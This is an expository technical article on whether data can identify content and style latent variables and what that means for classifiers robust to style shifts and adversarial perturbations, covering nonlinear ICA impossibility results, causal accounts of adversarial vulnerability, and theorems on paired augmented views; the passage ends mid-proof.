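# Identifiability of content and style, and what it implies for robust classifiers

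## What content, style and identifiability mean

Content and style are two kinds of hidden variable in a model of how an image or text is produced. Content determines what the thing is, and therefore its correct label. Style is everything else, such as colour, lighting and viewpoint in an image, or register and layout in a text. Identifiability, a concept from statistics, concerns whether observed data determine the hidden variables behind them. If a learning procedure could provably recover content without style, a classifier built on the result would give the same answer however the style changed, even if someone changed it to fool the classifier.

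### The generative model

Take a collection of computer-rendered pictures, each showing one object: a hare, a teapot or a horse, in any colour. The task is to name the object, for which shape matters and colour does not. Write $c$ for the shape, $s$ for the colour and $f$ for the rendering process that turns both into pixels:

$$z = (c, s), \qquad x = f(z).$$

We write $z$ for all the hidden variables together. The function $f$ is called the mixing function because every pixel on the object depends on both shape and colour, so no group of pixels holds the colour alone. In realistic cases, $c$ and $s$ are each vectors of several numbers. The learner gets $x$, perhaps with a label $y$, but never $c$ or $s$. It learns an encoder $g$, a function that maps $x$ back to a list of numbers called the code. The pictures that $f$ can produce form the data manifold, a thin surface in the space of all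 possible pixel grids, most of which look like static.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, draw the line between $c$ and $s$ by comparing two views of the same thing, such as a picture and a recoloured copy. Content is the part of $z$ that the two views always share, and style is the part that may differ. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, illustrate the same model with handwritten digits, where the identity of the digit is content and the colours of digit and background are style.

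Arguments about robustness also need content to determine the label, but what stays the same across views may not do so. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, ask in a footnote whether grey is an integral part of "elephant" or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Someone who makes views by recolouring pictures has already made grey part of style, perhaps without noticing, whether or not the label depends on it.

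### Identifiability, and what "up to an ambiguity" means

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations must be the same value:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

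Their example is a coin. If $\theta$ is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and printing "heads" when the number is positive. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses will recover $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately. Because the problem lies in the model rather than the estimation method, a larger network or a better optimiser would not help.

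The ratio, though, can be recovered exactly, and a partial answer like this is often enough. This motivates a looser notion, identifiability up to an ambiguity, in which the data determine the answer except for a stated set of changes. The classic case is two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, say $x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 + 3s_2$, and the task is to recover the voices $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the recordings alone. Doubling $s_1$ and halving its weights leaves both recordings unchanged, and so does swapping the names of the speakers. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes these changes of scale and order, together with constant shifts, and notes that under suitable assumptions nothing else is ambiguous. A theorem in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) covers linear mixing.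 If the sources (here, the voices) are independent and non-constant, and at most one of them is Gaussian (normally distributed), then any linear unmixing that yields independent outputs recovers the sources up to order and scale.

The Gaussian exception is a case of real non-identifiability. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent standard normal variables. A learner could return these two blends instead of the voices, adjust the weights to match, and fit the recordings exactly as well. Forré stresses that the data lack the information needed to tell the blends from the voices, so the ambiguity is not an artefact of the proof.

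Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the encoder is used. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) compares an encoder that outputs the horizontal and vertical position of a small figure with one that outputs their sum and difference. An editor who wants to move the figure sideways by changing one output needs the first encoder. A classifier that reads both outputs can do equally well with either, since each code is an invertible function of the other. Blending position with colour would hurt a classifier.

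A robust classifier therefore needs content to be identified only as a whole block, not coordinate by coordinate. A code $\hat{c} = g(x)$ block-identifies content if $\hat{c} = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. In the running example, the code may encode shape in any reversible way, but it must keep all the information about shape and none about colour beyond what shape implies. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that paired views can block-identify content under certain conditions.

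### Two kinds of attack

A classifier assigns each input one label from a finite list. Training chooses its parameters $\theta$ to keep the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where the loss measures how badly the prediction for input $x$ misses the correct label $y$. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, broadly define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces modern work on the subject to 2013, when two groups independently found that they could use gradients to compute such inputs for neural networks. It also notes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

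Most of that work concerns norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker takes a picture $x$ and adds a change $\delta$ whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A usual budget for small colour photographs is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on a scale of 255, which a person will hardly notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective in which the attacker moves inside the average:

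$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

If the inner maximum is small for a given picture, no permitted change to that picture can make the loss large. This guarantee covers changes in every direction in pixel space, including those that lead to pictures no rendering process would produce.

A style shift replaces $s$ with some $s'$, leaves $c$ unchanged, and renders the result, so the classifier receives $f(c, s')$. An attacker may pick the worst $s'$ for each picture, or the distribution of styles may have changed since training. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define their goal in the second way, as the worst expected loss over all distributions that interventions on style can produce. They measure distance between distributions along the style variables only, and contrast this with the general-purpose distances that others use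 for adversarial examples.

One of their experiments shows how much a style shift can increase errors even without an attacker. They trained a network to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses, using a training set in which the pictures with glasses had lower image quality. On new pictures with the same pattern, the network's error rate was 2%. When they reversed the pattern, so that the pictures with glasses had higher quality, the error rate rose to 65%, which is worse than guessing.

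Style changes and small pixel changes overlap only in very slight recolourings. Repainting a brown hare white may change thousands of pixel values by a hundred steps or more, far outside a budget of eight, but the result is still an ordinary picture of a hare. A faint pattern of plus and minus eight leaves the hare brown, and recolouring generally could not produce that pattern. Gilmer and colleagues similarly distinguish attackers whose changes must be undetectable from those who need only preserve content, such as a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight, so robustness to eight steps per pixel is of little use against this attack.

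### The causal account of adversarial vulnerability

Why, then, would anyone expect a separation of content from style to help with adversarial examples in the usual, norm-bounded sense? The most direct argument comes from Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*. They group all causes of a natural image $X$ into content $C$ and style $S$, assume that the two are independent, and assume that only content affects the label $Y$. That gives the graph

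$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y.$$

The attacker's perturbation $E$ is a separate node that depends on the image $X$, the label and the network's parameters. The attacker adds $E$ to $X$ to get the perturbed image $\tilde{X}$.

In this graph, style and label are unrelated unless the image is given. They can then become correlated, because $X$ is a common effect of $S$ and $C$. For example, let $c$ and $s$ be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the "image" be their sum. If the sum is 1, $c$ and $s$ must be opposites, so $s$ predicts $c$ perfectly, and with it the label. Zhang and colleagues call this correlation spurious because style has no causal effect on the label. A network can fit it and do well on ordinary test data, where the correlation persists.

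They then split the prediction on a perturbed image over the possible styles:

$$P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X}) = \sum_s P_\theta(s \mid \tilde{X})\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X}, s).$$

An attacker could in principle alter either factor, but an imperceptible change hardly affects a picture's style. That leaves the second factor, the association between style and label given the image. The attacker finds a perturbation that makes this association drastically different from the natural one, and a network that relied on it misclassifies the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely too much on correlations between style and label.

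If that is right, the remedy seems to be a classifier that computes its answer from $c$ alone, since it would have no association between style and label for an attacker to exploit. But data sets contain pictures and labels, not $c$, and Zhang and colleagues name the lack of supervision on content as their reason for taking another route. Their defence aligns the network's behaviour on perturbed and natural images, and it reduces to the min-max objective above when two of its weights are zero. It improved measured robustness, but it did not rely on a provably recovered content code, so the improvement is weak evidence about what such a code would achieve. Identifiability theory appears to offer a way to obtain $c$ without labels for it.

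There are three reasons to be careful with this account. First, Zhang and colleagues based the graph on background knowledge about how images arise and did not infer it from data. Second, style and label are correlated only if the image leaves some doubt about content. In the toy case, the sum hides which coin came up 1. If the "image" showed both coins, $c$ would be known and $s$ would add nothing. von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that $f$ is invertible, so each picture determines both its shape and its colour. Under that assumption the path from style to label closes, and any reliance on style must have another source, such as imperfect learning or a training set in which colour and shape happen to be correlated. Third, the perturbation in the graph is $E$, not $S$. A classifier that ignores style is protected against style shifts more or less by definition, but a further argument is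 needed to show that it is protected against $E$.

The two papers also differ on where style comes from. Zhang and colleagues treat style as independent of content, so colour alone would give no information about shape. von Kügelgen and colleagues allow content to cause style, but never the reverse. In the image dataset they built to test their theory, the hares tend to match the colour of their surroundings, as some wild hares do. Timilsina and colleagues also object that independence is often unrealistic, since the lighting of a scene depends on the objects in it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen let style depend on the label, as in the photographs with glasses.

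When content, such as shape, influences style, such as colour, colour alone can help predict the label, and training rewards a network for using it. A code that contains only shape will also predict colour to some extent, because shape does, so predicting colour is not in itself a defect. A code is defective if it has leakage, meaning that it changes with style while content stays the same.

Building a classifier on content, or judging a claim to have built one, requires answering four questions, each of which presupposes an answer to the one before. The first is whether the available data can be used to separate content from style at all. If so, the second is what signal makes this possible, whether the distribution of images alone, pairs of views, or something else. The third is what the resulting code guarantees, and under what assumptions about $f$ and about how style relates to content.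 The fourth is whether the guarantee covers only attacks that shift style or also norm-bounded perturbations.

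## Checking whether the data can separate content from style at all

Without labels or pairs, a collection of pictures, however large, does not determine which hidden variables are content unless we make assumptions about how the pictures arise. Labels can make an ordinary classifier ignore style, though they usually don't identify the hidden variables. Whether they do make it ignore style depends largely on which combinations of content and style the data set contains.

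### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose that one number $c$ describes an object's shape, that another number $s$ describes its colour, and that the two are independent standard normal variables. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$c' = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s' = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

As with the two Gaussian voices earlier, the new pair is again independent and standard normal, because $c'^2+s'^2 = c^2+s^2$ and the density depends only on that sum. Now define a second mixing function that undoes the rotation before it renders the picture:

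$$f'(c',s') = f\!\left(\frac{c'-s'}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{c'+s'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For every picture, $f'(c',s') = f(c,s)$. The two models therefore predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, whether $f$ is linear or not.

The original and rotated models define content differently. Recolouring an object with $c=1$ from $s=1$ to $s=-1$ leaves its content at 1 in the original model but lowers its "content" from 1.41 to 0 in the rotated model.

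Suppose the correct label is 1 when $c>0$ and 0 otherwise. The best classifier that reads only $c'$ answers 1 when $c'>0$. It is wrong on a quarter of the pictures, because $c$ and $c+s$ have opposite signs with probability 1/4. An attacker who controls colour can make it wrong every time by choosing $s=-2c$, which turns $c+s$ into $-c$. So $c'$ has leakage in the worst sense, and the pictures give no evidence that it is the wrong code.

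### The general impossibility results

Non-Gaussian latents remove this ambiguity when the mixing is linear, but not when it is nonlinear. Independent component analysis (ICA) means recovering independent hidden variables from mixtures of them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than trivial ways like order and scale. The 1999 journal version is the usual reference.

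One of their two constructions goes back to Darmois in the early 1950s. Take a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace each by a percentile:

$$d_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad d_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The second number, $d_2$, is the rank of $x_2$ among pictures that share the same $x_1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 within every such group, so knowing $x_1$ gives no information about $d_2$. The two outputs are therefore independent, whatever the distribution of the pixels.

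They need not be the true latents. Let $x_1 = c+s$ and $x_2 = s$, with $c$ and $s$ standard normal as before, and write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A short calculation gives

$$d_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad d_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

which is the 45-degree rotation again. If we start from $x_2$ instead, the same recipe returns $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(c)$, the correct answer. Both pairs of outputs are independent and both explain the data perfectly. As *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* points out, the order of the pixels is arbitrary, so nothing favours one answer over the other.

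Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the construction can also start from any other function of the picture, which makes almost anything an "independent component". *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, on independence alone, any observed variable, such as a single pixel of an image, could count as one. The construction produces independent outputs even when the true latents are dependent, so independence in a learned code is not evidence that the true latents are independent.

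The other construction scrambles the latents without changing their distribution. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which points are spread evenly over the square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Points more than 0.9 from the centre stay where they are, and a point at distance $r \le 0.9$ turns about the centre by an angle of $3.6\,(r-0.9)$ radians. A point at distance 0.1 turns by about 165 degrees. Each ring only rotates, so the points still cover the square evenly, but inside the disc each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

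*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a result of this type for any set of two or more independent latents with a density. Infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution of the latents unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one, almost everywhere. The proof converts each latent to its percentile and then to a standard normal value, rotates, and converts back. With latents uniform on $[0,1]$ and the rotation above, $(c,s)=(0.9,\,0.5)$ becomes $(1.28,\,0)$, then $(0.91,\,-0.91)$, then $(0.82,\,0.18)$. If only the style changes, from 0.5 to 0.1, the new first coordinate drops from 0.82 to 0.50.

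Because every new latent depends on every old one, the result also rules out block identification, the weaker goal that a classifier needs. Dropping the independence assumption doesn't help. If content influences style, we can write $s$ as a function of $c$ and an independent noise variable, then scramble $c$ with the noise. The new pair has the same joint distribution as the old one, but its "content" still depends on the original style.

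These results rule out any procedure that recovers content for every smooth invertible $f$ from independent samples of $x$ alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data, because a code that separates the latents of one model must mix those of another model that generates the same distribution of $x$. A procedure may still succeed on a particular data set if its built-in assumptions happen to suit how the images arose, but no one can confirm that match from the images alone.

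In practice the match was unreliable, at least for the methods of the time. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the latents, while the settings and random seed seemed to matter more. Settings that worked well on one data set beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an enlarged version of the study, covers over 14,000 models and eight data sets. It again found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true latents.

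### Restrictions that restore identifiability

Each construction above absorbs the scrambling into a new mixing function $f'$. If we restrict the allowed functions enough, the twin models are ruled out. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) analyzes several such restrictions when the latents are independent. Requiring the mixing function to be conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, is enough for identifiability, but requiring it to preserve volume is not.

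Between them lie the orthogonal functions, for which

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

In words, a slight change of shape and a slight change of colour alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability for this class, which roughly means that gradually deforming the right solution cannot produce a wrong one. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves full identifiability, up to order and a rescaling of each latent. The proof does not require the latents to be independent, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

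Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both satisfy orthogonality. Every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the largest distances from the centre occur only at angles pointing towards the corners. Requiring all combinations to occur therefore selects the Cartesian pair.

| Assumption about $f$ | Can the data identify independent latents? |
|---|---|
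| Linear | Yes, with at most one Gaussian latent |
| Conformal | Yes, with at most one Gaussian latent (for exactly two latents, the proof assumes bounded ranges) |
| Orthogonal | Locally, by Buchholz and colleagues; fully, by Simon and colleagues, under extra conditions |
| Volume-preserving | No, not even locally |
| Any smooth invertible function | No |

Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility results, but the two are compatible because those results concern unrestricted mixing. The theorem also has substantial extra conditions. The function $f$ must be analytic (locally equal to its power series), and any interaction between latents that appears when several vary together must also appear when they vary one at a time. For photographs, nobody can check orthogonality directly because it concerns derivatives with respect to unobserved variables. It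 seems plausible for an object's colour and position, but less so for lighting and shape, which both alter the shading of the same pixels.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists other restrictions that researchers have used, such as requiring functions to be close to linear, piecewise affine or additive. Researchers have also assumed sparsity, meaning that each latent affects only some of the pixels.

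We can also restrict the latents rather than $f$. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider latents whose distribution changes across known segments of the data, such as periods of a recording. The latents must be independent within every segment, so each segment adds constraints. A scrambling that preserves independence in one segment will generally break it in another. Time dependence within a signal has a similar effect. Independent samples from a single distribution have neither time dependence nor segments with different distributions, so they don't provide these extra constraints.

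### What labels add when every combination occurs

A class label rarely works as the segment, though it could in principle. The proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch requires more segments than latents, and the distribution of every latent must change across segments. A yes-or-no label supplies two segments, enough for one latent. If style has the same distribution under every label, the proof does not apply, however many labels there are.

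A classifier, however, does not need the latents. Assume three things:

1. The picture determines its content, so that $c = c(x)$ for some function.
2. The label depends on content alone: once $c$ is known, neither $s$ nor $x$ adds information about $y$.
3. Every combination of $c$ and $s$ occurs in the training distribution.

Then

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, c(x)) = P(y \mid c(x)).$$

The first step holds because $c(x)$ adds no information to $x$, and the second is assumption 2. The best ordinary classifier, which picks the most probable label given the picture, therefore gives $f(c,s)$ and $f(c,s')$ the same label. Assumption 3 ensures that training determines its label for both pictures, so an attacker can't change the label by changing only style. With continuous latents, training determines the label for almost all pictures, and a continuous predictor extends this to the rest.

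Data can separate content from style even when the two are not independent. If 90% of hares are brown and 90% of teapots are white, the training set still contains white hares labeled as hares, and a classifier that labels them as teapots will have a higher training loss.

The same calculation blocks the path from style to label on which Zhang and colleagues base their account of adversarial vulnerability. If $x$ determines $c$, then $c$ is constant given $x$ and cannot correlate with style. Hence $P(y \mid x, s) = P(y \mid x)$ for every style $s$ compatible with the picture. This argument covers only pictures that $f$ can produce, and a norm-bounded perturbation may create one that $f$ cannot.

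The latents are still unidentified. If $(c,s)$ is again uniformly distributed over the square, with label 1 when $c>0$, we can twist a disc of radius 0.4 around the point $(0.5,\,0)$ as Ghosh and colleagues do. The disc lies entirely in the half where $c>0$, so no label changes, and the twisted latents satisfy all three assumptions. No procedure can tell them from the originals, even with labels. Yet the best classifier is the same under both descriptions, because it only needs to know the sign of $c$, which the labels determine.

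The first assumption matters more than it may seem. Suppose that pictures are blurred, so that the best reading of an object's shape is right only 80% of the time, while colour matches shape 90% of the time. All combinations occur. When the blurred shape suggests a teapot but the colour suggests a hare, the probability of a teapot is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31,$$

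taking hares and teapots as equally common and the blur as unrelated to colour. The best ordinary classifier therefore follows colour whenever the two cues conflict. Its error rate is 10% on ordinary data and 100% against an attacker who swaps the colours. A classifier that reads only the blurred shape errs 20% of the time in both settings. Here robustness has a real price in ordinary accuracy, and ordinary training will not pay it.

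Assumption 2 can fail too. For text, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) proposes a graph in which variables such as writing style influence both the text and the label. If annotators tend to rate a politely worded complaint as a favourable review, politeness predicts the label even when the content is the same. The best ordinary classifier will then use politeness, no matter how many combinations of content and style the data contain.

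### What goes wrong when combinations are missing

Suppose every training picture shows either a brown hare with label 0 or a white teapot with label 1, and the two are equally common. Shape and colour then both match the label in every picture. The label could indicate the object, in which case shape is content and colour is style, or it could indicate the colour, in which case the roles are reversed. Both cases produce the same training distribution, so any learning procedure must treat them identically.

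At test time, an adversary sets style against content. In either world the result is an even mixture of brown teapots and white hares, but the correct labels differ. Let $u$ be the probability that the classifier answers 1 for a brown teapot, and $v$ the probability that it answers 1 for a white hare. In the shape world a brown teapot has label 1 and a white hare has label 0. In the colour world it is the other way round. The error rates are

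$$e_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac12(1-u) + \tfrac12 v, \qquad e_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12(1-v),$$

and they add up to 1 for any $u$ and $v$. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more.

| Rule (all four are perfect on the training data) | Error in the shape world | Error in the colour world |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 0 | 1 |
| Follow colour | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 1 if either cue suggests 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
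| Guess when the cues conflict | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sum is exactly 1 only when the labels are equally common. If 90% of the pictures have label 1, a classifier that answers 1 whenever the cues conflict errs 10% of the time in each world, because it gets every picture with label 0 wrong. If we give the two labels equal weight when averaging the error, the sum is 1 again.

To a person, the label obviously names the object, but that knowledge comes from outside the data set, and a learner needs it in some form. A single labelled picture of a white hare would rule out one of the two worlds. Paired views provide such pictures by recolouring an object while keeping its label.

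Identifying the latents is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. In the twisted disc example, no learner can recover $c$, yet the best classifier ignores style. In the hares and teapots example, a learner could receive shape and colour directly, with no mixing to undo, and still have no way to guarantee robustness.

### A test for a data set

We can apply this to a real data set by first listing the style variables that an attacker or a new environment might change, and then asking three questions.

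1. **Does the label survive a change of style?** Restyle some examples and have people label them without seeing the original labels. If the labels change, the supposed style is partly content, or the labelling process depends on it.
2. **Does a single example settle its content?** Remove the style cue where possible, for instance by converting pictures to grey, and see how often people still agree on the label. If they often cannot, the best ordinary classifier may lean on style.
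3. **Does every label occur with every style?** Count the examples in each cell of a table of labels against styles.

Suppose the label names the object and the table shows 5,000 brown hares, 40 white hares, 4,960 white teapots and no brown teapots. The white hares rule out classifying by colour alone, but the rule "teapot only if it is teapot-shaped and white" still fits every example and fails on any brown teapot. More data from the same source would not fill the empty cell for brown teapots.

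Rare combinations can be almost as bad as missing ones. If one picture in 10,000 shows a brown teapot, a data set of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no brown teapots. Even a few dozen examples may have little influence on training.

If all three answers are yes, ordinary training can in principle produce a classifier that ignores the listed styles, and no identifiability theorem is needed. An empty cell means the data set needs new examples, paired views or an explicit assumption about which cue is content. Someone who claims to have extracted content from unlabelled, unpaired pictures needs to say instead which restriction on the mixing function or the latents makes that possible, and why it should hold for those pictures.

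The third question is the hardest to answer fully. Twenty yes-or-no style variables have more than a million combinations, so no realistic data set covers them all, and content usually varies within a label as well. Even a table with no empty cells covers only the variables someone listed. For everything else, robustness depends on how the network generalises to combinations missing from the training data.

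## Separating content from style with paired views

The true shape $c$ and the rotated code from the previous section, $c' = (c+s)/\sqrt2$, explain unpaired pictures equally well, but paired views can distinguish them. Suppose each picture is paired with a recoloured copy that has the same shape and a new colour $\tilde s$. The shape is equal within each pair, while the rotated code differs by $(s-\tilde s)/\sqrt2$, which has a mean square of 1 if the two colours are independent standard normal variables. A learner that looks for quantities that never change within a pair can therefore reject the rotated code without observing $c$ or $s$.

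von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this idea into three theorems, one for generative models, one for invertible encoders and one for ordinary neural-network encoders. The theorem for ordinary encoders is the closest to practice, but its proof has a gap, which Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, exposed with a counterexample. The part that matters most for robustness, that the code ignores style, survives.

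### Block-identifiability

Let content consist of $n_c$ variables and style of $n_s$ variables. Recall that an encoder $g$ with $n_c$ outputs block-identifies content if its code is an invertible function $h$ of content alone:

$$\hat c = g(f(c,s)) = h(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } s.$$

Such a code has no leakage and loses nothing about content.

Suppose content is the length of an object's ears, $c_1$, and the width of its body, $c_2$, and let $s$ be style. The code $(c_1+c_2,\; c_1-c_2)$ separates content from style because it determines both content variables and doesn't depend on $s$. The code $(c_1,\; c_2+0.1s)$ fails because it leaks style, and $(c_1,\; c_1)$ fails because it loses the body width. A constant code leaks no style but is useless for classification, so a proof that a code ignores style is not enough for a classifier, which also needs the code to preserve content.

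### What the theorems assume about pairs

The first view is $x = f(c,s)$, and the second is $\tilde x = f(\tilde c, \tilde s)$, with the same mixing function. To produce $\tilde s$, the model draws a random subset $A$ of the style variables, gives new values to the variables in $A$, and leaves the others alone. One augmentation might change hue and brightness, for example, and another only position. The theorems need four conditions:

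1. The mixing function $f$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
2. The density of the hidden variables is smooth, and $p(c,s) > 0$ for almost every combination of content and style.
3. The two views share content exactly: $\tilde c = c$ with probability 1.
4. Every style variable $s_l$ belongs to some subset $A$ that the model draws with positive probability. Given $A$, the density $p(\tilde s_A \mid s_A)$ is smooth, and it is positive for all $\tilde s_A$ in some open neighbourhood of $s_A$.

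The theorems also assume that all hidden variables are continuous and take values in an open region without holes, and that $n_c$ is known. They allow content variables to be correlated with one another and style to depend on content.

The second condition is the requirement from the previous section that every combination occurs. It fails if all hares in the original pictures are brown. Practitioners usually train on two augmented copies of each picture instead of an original and a copy, which can fix this if the recolouring is strong enough to produce hares of every colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note another advantage. If one augmentation changes the style variables in $A$ and the other those in $A'$, the copies differ in all the variables in either subset.

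The neighbourhood requirement in the fourth condition means that the new style values must be able to land anywhere close to the old ones. It is not enough for every style variable to change. If each augmentation turns the hue by exactly 120 degrees, the hue always changes but $\sin(3 \times \text{hue})$ never does, so a code could include it and still be equal across every pair. Similarly, if an augmentation always shifts two style variables by the same amount, their difference $s_1 - s_2$ stays fixed, and the code could include that too. The requirement excludes both cases. Real augmentations may well violate it, because, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, operations on pixels tend to change several hidden variables in a correlated way.

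### An augmentation as a counterfactual

The assumption that content stays fixed while style changes fits a causal model in which content may influence style but not the reverse:

$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s).$$

Here $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent background causes, which differ from picture to picture. An augmentation keeps both at the values they had for this picture and replaces the mechanism for style:

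$$\tilde s := \tilde f_s(c, u_s, u_A),$$

where $u_A$ is the randomness of the augmentation. The result answers a counterfactual question: what would this same picture have looked like if its style had come about differently? Causal theory calls the change a soft intervention, because it alters how style arises without setting it to one fixed value.

Suppose $s = c + u_s$, with $c$ and $u_s$ standard normal. A picture with $c = 1$ and $u_s = 0.5$ has $s = 1.5$. If the augmentation subtracts 2 from the style, the second view has $\tilde s = -0.5$ and still has $c = 1$. Style and content are correlated in the data set, so other pictures with $s = -0.5$ have content that averages $-0.25$. Pairing the original with one of these pictures would violate the third condition, because the two would differ in content as well as style.

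The quality of the counterfactual depends on whether the person designing the augmentation knows which operations leave content unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that relying on this knowledge arguably amounts to weak supervision. The example of brown hares and white teapots lacked this outside knowledge.

### The three theorems

**A generative model fitted to pairs.** The learner fits a model with its own mixing function $\hat f$, its own density over hidden variables and its own rule for changing style, all of which satisfy the conditions above. Maximum likelihood corresponds to the loss

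$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\big[\log \hat p(x,\tilde x)\big],$$

which is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. The theorem states that the first $n_c$ outputs of $\hat f^{-1}$ then block-identify content. In the fitted model, those outputs are equal across the two views by construction. Since the fitted and true distributions match, they must be equal on real pairs too. The drawback is that generative models of pictures are hard to scale, at least in the form that the theorem needs.

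**An invertible encoder.** The learner trains a smooth, invertible encoder $g$ that outputs as many numbers as there are hidden variables, and penalises differences in the first $n_c$ of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[\big\|g(x)_{1:n_c} - g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The minimum is zero, because the true inverse $f^{-1}$ reaches it. Any other invertible encoder that reaches zero also block-identifies content. An invertible encoder cannot reach zero by discarding information, as a constant encoder would. Architectures such as normalising flows guarantee invertibility, but the constraint makes them hard to scale to large images.

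**An arbitrary encoder with maximum entropy.** Here $g$ can be any smooth function that outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1. Since it need not be invertible, a second term replaces that safeguard:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align+ent}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\big\|^2\Big] - H(g(x)).$$

$H$ is the differential entropy, $H(\hat c) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(\hat c)]$, which increases as the codes spread out more evenly. According to the theorem as published, every minimiser block-identifies content.

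### Why the code cannot depend on style

All three proofs show, as an intermediate step, that the codes of the two views are equal with probability 1 at the optimum. Let $h(c,s)$ be one output of the content code, written as a function of the true hidden variables. Then $h(c,s) = h(c,\tilde s)$ for almost every pair. Suppose, for contradiction, that $h$ depends on style somewhere.

1. Then there is a style variable $s_l$ and a point $(c^*, s^*)$ at which the derivative $\partial h/\partial s_l$ is not zero.
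2. The derivative is continuous, so $h$ strictly rises or strictly falls as $s_l$ moves through a short interval around $s^*_l$. Choose one style with $s_l$ slightly above $s^*_l$ and another with $s_l$ slightly below, and keep everything else the same. The two codes differ.
3. Because $h$ is continuous, the codes still differ if we move $c$, $s$ and $\tilde s$ a little. There is therefore a whole open region of triples $(c, s, \tilde s)$ in which the paired codes differ.
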